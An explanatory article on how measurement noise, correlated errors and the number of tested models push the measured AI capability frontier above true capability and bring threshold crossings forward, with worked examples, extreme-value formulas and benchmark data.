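# How noise and the number of models shift the measured AI capability frontier

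## What is the capability frontier, and why is it a maximum?

The AI capability frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached by a given date. Nobody can observe capability directly, so in practice the frontier is the highest score any model has achieved on a test. Researchers, companies and governments use it to describe how good AI is, how fast it is improving, and when it first became able to do a particular task.

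Because the frontier is a maximum, it can move even when models haven't improved. Test scores contain some luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. Each additional model tested is another chance for a lucky score, so the measured frontier can exceed every model's true ability. How much this matters depends mostly on how noisy the tests are and how closely matched the top models are.

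### Drawing the frontier

The capability frontier is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Testers score each model on the benchmark, put the models in order of release date, and record the best score achieved up to each date. This series of best scores is called a running maximum, and it can rise but never fall. On a chart it looks like a staircase, where each step up is a model that beat all earlier ones and each flat stretch is a period in which no new model did.

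To date a capability, an analyst draws a horizontal line across the staircase at a threshold score and finds the first step that reaches it. The date of that step is the first crossing, the earliest date on which any model's measured score reaches the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the ECI data of 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.55 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.71 on 23 April. The first crossing of 160 is therefore 23 April 2026, a date that depends on a single model's score.

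Analysts also use the frontier to express a gap between models as a length of time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Published trend lines commonly use this kind of selection. Epoch AI took the running maximum of ECI scores across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, which left 17 points for the trend line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the label "SOTA (state of the art) on release" for the rule that a model is included only if it scored strictly higher than all previous releases. According to that analysis, this has been the default both at Epoch AI and at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Outside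 these two groups, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 academic papers that test language models, defines the frontier as the model with the highest ECI score among those publicly available when each test took place.

What counts as one model is less obvious. Most current models have a setting for how long they may reason before answering, and a longer setting usually costs more and scores better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, lists models together with their settings in its October ranking, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)". Here, "entrant" means anything that can set the frontier, whether a model, a variant of a model or one configuration of it.

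The ECI has one entry per model, but that entry can combine results from several configurations. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and inference provider (the company whose servers run the model), to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Each model's ECI score is therefore already built from maxima before the running maximum is taken, and the frontier is selected from more configurations than the 264 models the index currently covers.

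### The case for using a maximum

Defining the frontier as a maximum makes sense because one model that can do a task is enough to show that AI can do it, however many weaker models fail. An average would depend mostly on which kinds of models people release. Epoch AI's index, for example, includes small open models that score below 100 as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.48. Releasing many more small models would lower the average even though the best model had not become any worse.

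Ignoring the maximum can mislead readers about what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper in their audit tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the frontier of its time, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet they estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a class, so a clinician or policymaker who reads one could easily conclude that AI fails at a task that newer models might handle.

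A maximum discards nearly all the data, including near misses. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Opus 5 came within 0.9 points of the record in July 2026 but does not appear on the frontier. A tiny lead, however, is enough to set a new record. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.29 points in October 2025, even though GPT-5's score of 150 was well within GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval of 148.88 to 152.47.

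In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how long each model stays on top. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, while the leaders since then, through June 2026, lasted a median of about seven weeks. The analysis counts any increase as a change at the top, whether or not it is statistically significant, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some leads ended on differences within the confidence intervals. Several leads would be moderately longer if only significant changes counted, so some increases in the measured frontier may not reflect increases in capability.

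### True capability and measurement noise

To say what "may not be a step in capability" means, it helps to split each score into two parts:

measured score = true capability + measurement noise

A model's true capability is the score it would average over unlimited test items and unlimited runs, under stated conditions. The definition uses unlimited items because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and another selection of equal difficulty would suit a given model slightly better or worse. It uses unlimited runs because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next.

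The stated conditions are the prompt, the tools, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of attempts, and they can change a score substantially. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, its published accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 65%. Epoch AI ran the model on the same benchmark 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. A ten-point gap is too large to explain by chance over 16 runs, and Epoch AI attributed it to differences in evaluation settings. On the definition above, the model has a different true capability under each set of conditions, so both scores may be correct.

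Measurement noise is the part of the difference between a model's measured score and its true capability that would change if someone repeated the test. Since true capability is the average score over all possible repeats, noise averages out to zero, and a single test of one model neither overstates nor understates its capability on average. Noise stops averaging out to zero only when we select the highest score from several models.

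Some errors are not noise in this sense. If a developer has tuned a model to a particular benchmark, the score will overstate the model's general ability on every retest. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations of its index, and also accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. Cherry-picking mixes the two kinds of error, because a developer who runs a test several times and publishes the best run has already taken a maximum over noise. To counter this, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome.

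The index itself uses a similar split between capability and noise. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on each benchmark depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and actual scores scatter around it by an amount that varies by benchmark. This scatter is somewhat broader than measurement noise, because a model that is unusually strong at mathematics would beat its expected score on a mathematics benchmark every time it was tested.

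### Progress and error

More entrants can raise the measured frontier in two ways. First, when more companies train more models, using different methods and sizes, it is more likely that one of the models is truly better than anything before it. This is progress even if the developer was partly lucky, for instance because one training run happened to turn out well, since the model has the capability and will show it again on a retest. Second, each additional model brings another draw of measurement noise, which makes it more likely that a large positive error raises the measured frontier.

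To see the error on its own, suppose five companies each release a model with a true capability of 60%, and each model takes a 100-question test once. On a test of this length, such a model's score typically differs from 60% by about five points in either direction.

| Release | True capability | Measured score | Measured frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| March | 60 | 63 | 63 |
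| May | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| July | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| September | 60 | 59 | 67 |

The last column rises nine points in six months, and would first cross a threshold of 65 in July, even though capability did not improve. The top model holds the record only because it was the luckiest of the five. If its developer tested it on 100 fresh questions, the best guess for its new score would be 60.

Suppose instead that the five models truly have capabilities of 58, 63, 55, 67 and 59, and that the test is so long that luck hardly affects the scores. The measured scores and the chart are the same as before, but this time the July model really is the best, and the frontier did cross 65.

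To tell which of the two cases holds, we need more than the five scores. We also need a separate estimate of the noise, either from the length of the test or from testing the same model repeatedly. If noise is unrelated to capability, the variance of the measured scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is on average the sum of two variances, one from the real spread among the models and one from measurement error. The scores in the table have a variance of about 22. Luck on a 100-question test produces a variance of about 24 by itself, so these scores show no sign of real spread. If the same scores had come from a 10,000-question test, luck would account for only about 0.24 of the 22, and nearly all of the differences would be real.

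In most actual cases both effects are present, and the measured frontier is then too high on average. The measured score of the truly best model equals its true capability on average. The measured frontier is the maximum of a set that includes this score, so it can never be lower than the score, but it is higher whenever a weaker model gets lucky enough to score above the best one. The measured frontier is therefore on average at least as high as the true one, and strictly higher if there is any chance that another model scores above the best one.

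The error should therefore be small when one model is far ahead and larger when several are close together. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the four highest-scoring models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were within 1.5 points of each other, and each had a 90% interval about six points wide. Luck may well have determined which of the four held the record. By contrast, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, more than eleven points above Claude Fable 5's June record. Noise of the size described above seems unlikely to have produced most of that jump.

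The number of releases can distort a trend even without noise. A running maximum stays flat between records, even though developers keep improving their unreleased models. If they start to release more often, the maximum follows this improvement more closely. As Epoch AI points out, this can look like faster progress even if the underlying improvement hasn't sped up. Epoch AI addresses this by drawing sloping lines between the records, which removes the flat stretches but not any luck in the record scores.

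A narrow lead in a ranking may come down to which model was luckier on the test. In the October index from Artificial Analysis, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Forecasters fit lines to record scores and extend them, so luck in the records can shift the line or change its slope. Several AI developers have also published frontier safety policies, which set out what safeguards a given capability calls for, so a lucky score could trigger a costly safeguard before any model has that capability.

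## How far above the truth is the highest of many noisy scores?

If ten equally capable models take a test and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true capability. With a hundred models, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations above. (The standard deviation measures how far a single score typically lands from its average.) On a 100-question test where every model has a true capability of 60%, as in the earlier example, the highest score would on average be 7.5 percentage points too high with ten models and 12.3 points too high with a hundred.

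These figures assume that the models are equally good and that the noise in each model's score is independent. In practice, models often fail the same questions, and some models are better than others. Both facts reduce the error.

### The distribution of a maximum

Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The highest of n scores is at most x exactly when all n scores are. If the scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the n probabilities multiply:

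P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)^n

When F(x) is between 0 and 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. So a score that one model would almost never reach can be quite likely to appear among many models.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Each classifier predicts 20 flips of a fair coin, so its true accuracy is 50%. Each has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 18 flips right. With 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that none does so is 0.9998^1000, or about 82%. There is therefore an 18% chance that at least one will appear to predict coin flips with at least 90% accuracy, even though nobody has cheated, seen the answers or tuned a program to the test.

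### The expected maximum for normal noise

A test score is an average over many questions, so its error roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Differentiating F(x)^n gives the probability density of the highest error, and averaging over that density gives its expected value. In units of one standard deviation:

expected highest error = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal error is below x. The integral has no simple formula for general n, but a computer can evaluate it easily. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to n = 200. The table below gives some of these values, along with a common approximation, √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column converts the exact values into percentage points for the 100-question test, on which one standard deviation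 is 4.9 points.

| Number of models | Expected highest error (standard deviations) | √(2 ln n) | Points on a 100-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 12.3 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 13.5 |

In the earlier example, the best of five equal models scored 67 instead of 60. That is hardly unusual, since the table shows that the highest of five scores is on average 5.7 points too high. We call the average amount by which the highest measured score exceeds the best model's true capability the "lift".

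If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the lift for n equal models is at most σ√(2 ln n). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive δ, e^(δ × highest error) is at most the sum of e^(δ × error) over all n models, because the highest error supplies one of the terms. If the errors are normal, each term averages e^(σ²δ²/2), so the sum averages n·e^(σ²δ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so e^(δ × expected highest error) is also at most n·e^(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected highest error is at most (ln n)/δ + σ²δ/2. This bound is smallest when δ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

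The bound is more than double the exact value for two models and still 21% too high for a hundred. It is useful mainly because it shows how the highest score's error grows with the number of models, and because it holds even if the errors are not independent. According to *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), independent normal errors come as close to the bound as any normal errors can when n is large, so the table is close to a worst case for normal noise, at least with many models.

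### Why noise matters more than the number of models

The lift grows slowly with n because large normal errors are rare. An error exceeds two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, so we should expect one that large in about every 44 models. We should expect one above three standard deviations in about every 740 models, and one above four in about every 32,000. Doubling the number of models from five to ten adds 0.38 standard deviations to the lift, but doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.24.

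The lift is exactly proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise, because doubling σ doubles every error, including the highest. Luck in the answers to a test shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test four times as long has half the lift. A hundred models on a 400-question test have a lift of 6.1 points, less than the 7.5 points for ten models on a 100-question test.

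Møllersen and Holsbø's calculations show the same pattern. Their standard case has 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and a test of 3,000 items. The expected best score is 91.73%, a lift of 1.73 points, even though luck moves a single score by only about 0.55 points. When Møllersen and Holsbø varied one number at a time, they got these results:

| Classifiers | Test items | Expected best score (true accuracy 90%) |
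|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

Increasing the number of classifiers fiftyfold raised the expected best score by only 0.61 points. Cutting the test from 10,000 items to 1,000 roughly tripled the gap between the expected best score and the truth, from 0.96 points to 2.94.

A test can also be noisier than its number of items suggests. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated a medical test with 3,000 items, of which only 51 were positive cases. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Every classifier had a true AUC of 0.90, but the highest score among 1,000 classifiers averaged 0.956. Most of the noise came from having so few positive cases, and the 2,949 negative cases did little to reduce it.

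### When noise is not normal

The slow growth in the table depends on how quickly the normal curve's upper tail thins out. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem limits what can happen with other kinds of noise. It applies to the highest of n independent errors from the same distribution, shifted and rescaled as n grows so that it doesn't drift away or collapse to a single value. If the distribution of this adjusted maximum settles into a stable shape, that shape must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull family. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, whose usual limit is the normal distribution.

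The Gumbel family is the limit for normal noise and for other noise whose large errors become rare at a roughly exponential rate or faster. However, it helps little in calculating the lift on a real benchmark, because normal maxima approach their limit extremely slowly. Fisher and Tippett noticed this in 1928, and *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), a mathematical survey, recommends a different approximation for numerical work for this reason. For a few dozen or a few hundred models, the exact values in the table are better.

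The reversed Weibull family suits scores that cluster near a fixed upper limit, such as 100%. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. The expected best of nine is 99%, and the expected best of 99 is 99.9%. Adding models still raises the maximum, but by less and less as it nears the limit. The limit hardly matters when scores are far below it. On the 100-question test, a model with a true capability of 60% would need an error of eight standard deviations to reach 100%, so the figures for normal noise still apply.

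Heavy tails, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve, lead to the Fréchet family. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) gives the Pareto distribution as an example. Its probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), and the highest of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α). If α is 3, each tenfold increase in entrants makes the highest error a little more than twice as large. With normal noise, going from 100 entrants to 1,000 increases it by only 29%.

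Percentage scores can't have truly heavy tails because they are capped, though an uncapped index could. Occasional large mistakes, such as those caused by marking software that fails on some runs, could also push the highest error above the figures for normal noise. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) shows how large it could get. If all models' errors have the same standard deviation and no two are negatively correlated, the expected highest error can reach (n−1)/√n standard deviations. For 100 models that is 9.9, compared with 2.51 for independent normal noise. In this extreme case, one random model in each batch gets a huge positive error and all the others get small negative ones. The variance alone can't rule this out, but real test noise is probably much closer to normal.

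### The winner's curse

The entry with the highest measured score tends to have been overestimated, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The idea comes from auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in 1971 for high-risk bidding, such as for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lease's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, recounts how geneticists and clinical researchers later met the same problem. The effect extends beyond first place. Among equally good models, scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low.

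*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same problem arises whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate, even if every estimate is right on average before the choice.

Repeating a whole contest might not reveal that the winning score is too high. In Møllersen and Holsbø's standard case, the winning score has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, a third of a single classifier's. If the organisers tested all 1,000 classifiers again on 3,000 new items, the winning score would again be close to 91.7%, though the winner would probably be different. To reveal the overestimate, they would have to retest only the original winner, whose expected score on new items is 90%.

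A lucky record also makes real improvement harder to recognise. Suppose a new classifier has a true accuracy of about 91.1%. This is the upper end of the 95% interval around a single 90% classifier, so a measured difference of this size would count as significant by common standards. But Møllersen and Holsbø calculate that the new classifier has only a 10% chance of matching the expected record of 91.73%, because it is scored once and the record is the highest of 1,000 scores. If it fell short, a chart of the capability frontier would stay flat even though models had improved.

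Møllersen and Holsbø also looked for the effect in three public contests on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. In a 2024 contest to predict obesity risk, 3,558 teams took a test of 13,840 items, and the best accuracy was 91.16%. The 95% interval around that score contained the scores of 921 teams. Møllersen and Holsbø then simulated the contest, treating each team's measured score as its true accuracy. The simulated winning score averaged 91.59%, and its 95% interval lay entirely above the actual winning score. So the measured scores must overstate the differences in true accuracy among the top teams.

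Shrinking the scores towards a common value gave an estimate of 90.50% for the best true accuracy. This is only 0.66 points below the highest measured score, but about a quarter of the teams had measured scores above 90.50%. The estimate could still be too high, because in simulations where the best true accuracy was 90%, the same method removed less than half of the amount by which noise had raised the top score.

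The correction was larger in a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer that appeared in fewer than 2% of the images. The winning AUC was 0.949. The corrected estimate was 0.899, and almost two thirds of the teams scored higher than that. This estimate treats the teams' errors as independent. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that this overstates the bias, because the teams trained on the same data and often started from similar models. They don't dispute that the winners deserved first place.

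In the third contest, on cassava leaf diseases, selection is unlikely to explain the winning score. The best team got 91.32% on about 15,000 images, and the next best got 90.43%, which was outside the winner's 95% interval. Even when Møllersen and Holsbø treated all 3,752 measured scores as true and simulated the contest again, the expected best score was below the actual winning score. A large number of entrants is therefore not enough to show that a record was lucky, because it also matters how many of them are close to the top.

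### When models share their errors

Models that take the same benchmark answer the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy ones, all the scores will be too high. Models also resemble one another, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. The errors in their scores are therefore likely to be positively correlated.

Suppose that any two models' errors have the same correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1. Each model's error can then be written as a shared part plus a separate part:

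error of model i = σ√ρ · S + σ√(1−ρ) · Eᵢ

S is a single draw of luck that affects every model, and each Eᵢ is a separate draw for one model. All are independent normal variables with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this step to analyse the maximum. Since S is the same for everyone, it can't affect which model comes first, and the highest error is the shared part plus the highest of the separate parts. The shared part averages zero, so the lift is:

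lift = √(1−ρ) × lift for independent errors

For ten equal models on the 100-question test, the numbers are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Lift (points) | Standard deviation of the shared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

A moderate correlation doesn't help very much. It takes a correlation of 0.75 to halve the lift.

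In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation of their standard case, a correlation of 0.36 lowered the expected best score from 91.73% to 91.40%, close to the formula's 91.38%. They based the correlation on leading image-recognition models, which had an average accuracy of 75.6% and agreed on 85% of items. But putting those two figures into their own equation for agreement gives a correlation of about 0.59, which would reduce the lift by 36% instead of 20%.

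Correlation makes the highest score less biased but not necessarily more reliable. In the same simulation, it nearly doubled the standard deviation of the best score, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, while the upper end of that score's 95% interval barely changed, from 92.13% to 92.07%. A record two points above the truth was therefore about as plausible as before, but the likely cause was now a test that suited all the classifiers rather than one classifier's luck.

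Adding models doesn't remove the error they share. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to shorten benchmarks, derives the standard deviation of the average error across many similar models. As the number of models grows, this falls towards σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single model's error and ρ is the correlation between models' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for 1,000 models is still 71% of σ.

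This shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it has little effect on a ranking, but it does affect when models cross a fixed threshold. If a benchmark's questions happen to add 3.5 points to every model's score, a generation of models with a true capability of 62% can pass a threshold of 65%. Running the same questions again won't correct this, so testers would need new questions of the same kind.

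### When models are not equally good

For two models of unequal capability with independent normal errors, the lift has an exact formula. Let Δ be the gap between their true capabilities, and let d = Δ/(σ√2), which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. Then:

lift = σ√2 · φ(d) − Δ · Φ(−d)

The error in the measured frontier is the highest score minus the best model's true capability. When the models are unequal, this differs from the winner's curse, which is the highest score minus the winning model's own true capability. Suppose the best model's true capability is 65%, and a model with a true capability of 60% wins with a score of 66%. The measured frontier is one point too high, but the winner's capability is overestimated by six points. The table gives the average of each error, in standard deviations of a single model's noise.

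| True gap between two models | Chance that the weaker one wins | Error in the frontier | Overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The error in the frontier falls faster, because when a weaker model wins, part of its luck only makes up the gap to the best model. On the 100-question test, a true lead of about 15 points (three standard deviations) reduces the lift from 2.8 points to 0.04. Adding more rivals has little effect if they are all far behind. With nine rivals, each three standard deviations below the best model, the lift is under 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for ten equal models.

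The winner's curse also fades as true capabilities separate, but more slowly. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values were equal, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall shrank to 0.54 when neighbouring options were one standard deviation apart, 0.21 when they were two apart and 0.07 when they were three apart.

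A wide spread of true capabilities does less to keep the highest score close to the truth when there are many models. Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true accuracies of their 1,000 classifiers evenly over 2.5 points, with the best at about 90%. That range is more than four times the standard deviation of a single score, but the expected best score was still 91.29%. About 220 of the classifiers were within one standard deviation of the best, and any of them could outscore it by chance. When the classifiers had both unequal accuracies and correlated errors, which they consider the most realistic case, the expected best score was about one point above the best true accuracy, compared with 1.73 points in the standard case.

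For AI models, then, the size of the error depends on how many are nearly tied for first place. The total number tested is a poor guide because hundreds of weak models add almost nothing to the error. For the four closely matched leaders in Epoch AI's September data, the published intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. If the four were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points above the truth on average, and shared errors would make this excess smaller. Claude Fable 5.2 later led them by about six of these standard deviations, a gap at which the excess is practically zero.

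## How much earlier does a noisy frontier reach a threshold?

If capability rises by g points a month and luck raises the highest score b points above the truth, the measured frontier will reach a threshold roughly b/g months too early. For example, a three-point increase from luck brings the first crossing forward by about three months if models improve by one point a month, and by about a year if they improve by a quarter of a point a month.

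As long as the lift stays the same, the measured frontier reaches every threshold early by the same amount, and the measured pace of progress is correct. The pace is wrong only if the lift changes over time, for instance because more models enter.

### The chance of an early crossing

The rule b/g is an approximation, but a simple model gives exact answers. Suppose developers release m models each month, and all the models released in month t have a true capability of gt. Their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of σ. A model stays below a threshold L if its error is less than L − gt, which has probability Φ((L − gt)/σ). There is no crossing by month T only if every model released so far has stayed below L, so the probabilities multiply:

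P(no crossing by month T) = Φ((L − g)/σ)^m × Φ((L − 2g)/σ)^m × … × Φ((L − Tg)/σ)^m

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) uses the same product to calculate how often a series with an upward trend sets records.

Let g be one point a month, σ be two points and L be 24 points, so that models truly reach the threshold in month 24. The table gives the chance that the measured frontier has already crossed the threshold.

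| Months before the true crossing | 1 model a month | 5 models a month | 20 models a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 39.3% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 74.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 96.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 73.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The median first crossing is the month in which this chance passes 50%. With one model a month, it is the month of the true crossing. With five models it comes two months earlier, and with 20, three months earlier. The average first crossing is 0.5, 2.3 and 3.5 months early with one, five and 20 models. For comparison, dividing the expected highest error among that many models by g gives 0, 2.3 and 3.7 months.

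Even with one model a month, and so no selection within a month, the frontier has a 47% chance of crossing the threshold early. One lucky score before month 24 is enough, and later scores can't undo it. An unlucky score in month 24 only delays the crossing until a later model passes.

A model that crosses two months early has a true capability two points below the threshold. If its developer retested it on new questions, it would have a 16% chance of reaching the threshold.

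### Slow progress

The lead depends on σ/g, the noise measured in months of progress. Halving the pace of progress therefore has the same effect as doubling the noise. The next table gives the median lead in months.

| Progress per month | Noise (σ) | 1 model a month | 5 models a month | 20 models a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 0 | 2 | 3 |
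| 0.5 points | 2 points | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Halving the pace of progress more than doubles the lead. With five models a month, the median lead grows from two months to six, although under the simple rule, b/g, it would only double. That rule counts only the models released in the current month. When progress is slow, models from several earlier months were also close enough to the threshold to cross it by luck.

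Both tables assume that all the models in a month are equally good, so m should be roughly the number of models nearly tied for first place.

The tables also assume that the models' errors are independent. If σ is two points and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error that all the models share has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. As long as testers keep using the same questions, the shared error would typically move the first crossing by about 1.4 months in either direction, however many models developers release.

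### How often do records occur?

Every step on the frontier is a record, a result that beats all earlier ones. Mathematicians have studied records since the 1950s, mostly for series with no trend. In such a series the latest of n results is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest. The expected number of records is then:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This holds for any continuous distribution of independent results, so it doesn't matter how noisy they are. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) gives expected totals of 2.93 records for 10 results, 5.19 for 100 and 7.49 for 1,000. A million results would produce only about 14. Glick checked the formula on 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver. The formula predicts 4.76 records per series, and the observed average was 4.77, counting both highs and lows and reading each series forwards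 and backwards.

Frontier charts usually look quite different from records set by noise alone, which bunch at the start and then tend to come further and further apart. After 100 results from equally good models, there is an even chance that none of the next 100 will set a record. Some waits are so long that the average wait for the next record is infinite.

Under a steady trend, where each result is on average c points better than the one before, the chance that a new result sets a record settles at a constant value above zero, provided the noise has a finite average. Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, proved limit theorems for the rate, timing and size of such records, including cases where neighbouring errors are correlated. They applied these theorems to 400- and 800-metre races. Borovkov (1999), in *On records and related processes for sequences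 with trends*, derived the long-run distributions of the waits between records and the size of the steps from one record to the next.

The rate has a simple formula when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with a scale of one point:

chance that the nth result is a record = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

If c is 0.1, the tenth result has a 15% chance of being a record, compared with 10% if there were no trend. The hundredth has a 9.5% chance, compared with 1%. A slow trend is therefore hard to detect in a short series but can be clear in a long one. The worked example assumes one model a month, normal noise of two points and progress of one point a month. About half of all months then produce a record, and each record is on average about two points higher than the last.

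### Can luck explain a run of records?

Counting records gives a rough test for real progress. According to Glick, a random series of 100 results has less than a 5% chance of containing ten or more records. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a public contest to train a language model in the shortest time. Contestants set 92 records between May 2024 and August 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 40 seconds. If entries had varied only by luck, contestants would have needed about 5 × 10^39 entries to expect 92 records. The contestants were really improving, because each record's code was public and the next contestant could build on it.

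Records can keep coming at a steady rate even when the contestants aren't getting better. Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews a model that the statistician Yang proposed for sport, in which the number of competitors grows but their ability stays the same. The chance of a record in any period is then the number of new competitors divided by the total so far, including the new ones. If the number of competitors grows by a factor of a each period, this chance settles at (a − 1)/a. If it doubled every year, half of all years would bring a record.

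More realistic growth has a much smaller effect. Yang estimated that the pool of Olympic athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which would produce a record at about 7% of Games. Yang concluded that this growth could not explain how often records were broken. If the number of AI models released each month kept quadrupling every two years, it would eventually produce a record about once every 18 months, even without any progress.

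Krug shows that noise that grows over time also adds records. If the noise is normally distributed and its standard deviation grows as a power of time, the expected number of records after n observations grows as (ln n)² instead of ln n.

The size of a record is often more informative than the number of records. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, took the winning results at the German athletics championships from 1973 to 1984 and predicted the best result of the next 12 years, assuming that athletes would not improve. In 18 of 22 disciplines, the actual best result was consistent with that prediction. It was clearly better only in the discus, the 110-metre hurdles and the two walking events.

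Gembris and colleagues applied the same method to the best results worldwide, using the 1980s to predict the 1990s. In 11 of 19 disciplines, the results fell outside the wider of their two prediction ranges. Nine of the 11 were better than predicted, and eight of those were running events. Luck could therefore account for most of the German records but not for much of the world's progress in running.

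Records usually reflect both luck and improvement. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) looked at records in several fields, including Formula 1 racing. Average performance rose only modestly as the competitions went on.

### Why a lucky record stands

A running maximum never corrects a score that was too high. Suppose a model sets a record by scoring six points above its true capability. If later scores had no noise, no model would beat that record until true capability had risen by six points, which takes six months at one point a month.

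Noise in later scores shortens the wait until another model beats the record, because it can raise a later model's score too. With noise of two points, the median wait is six months with one release a month, four months with five and three months with 20. During this time the measured frontier is flat, although true capability rises by several points.

The lucky score also gives every threshold between the old record and the new one the same crossing date. If the model had scored at its true capability, later models would have crossed these thresholds one after another over the following months.

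However, luck does not build up from one record to the next. The more capable a new model is, the less luck it needs to beat the old record. While progress continues at a steady pace, the measured frontier therefore stays a roughly constant distance above the true one on average. If progress stops, the gap slowly widens as more models enter.

### When the slope is wrong too

Analysts often fit trend lines to the frontier itself. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, fits straight lines and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the running maximum on each benchmark. On average, the slope of such a line is:

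measured pace = true pace + change in the lift per month

If noise and the number of entrants are constant, the lift is too, and the measured line runs parallel to the true one. An analyst would estimate the pace correctly but date every crossing too early. At the start of a series, however, the lift takes a few months to build up, so the measured line is slightly too steep. In the worked example with ten models a month, the lift starts at 3.1 points and levels off at 3.4.

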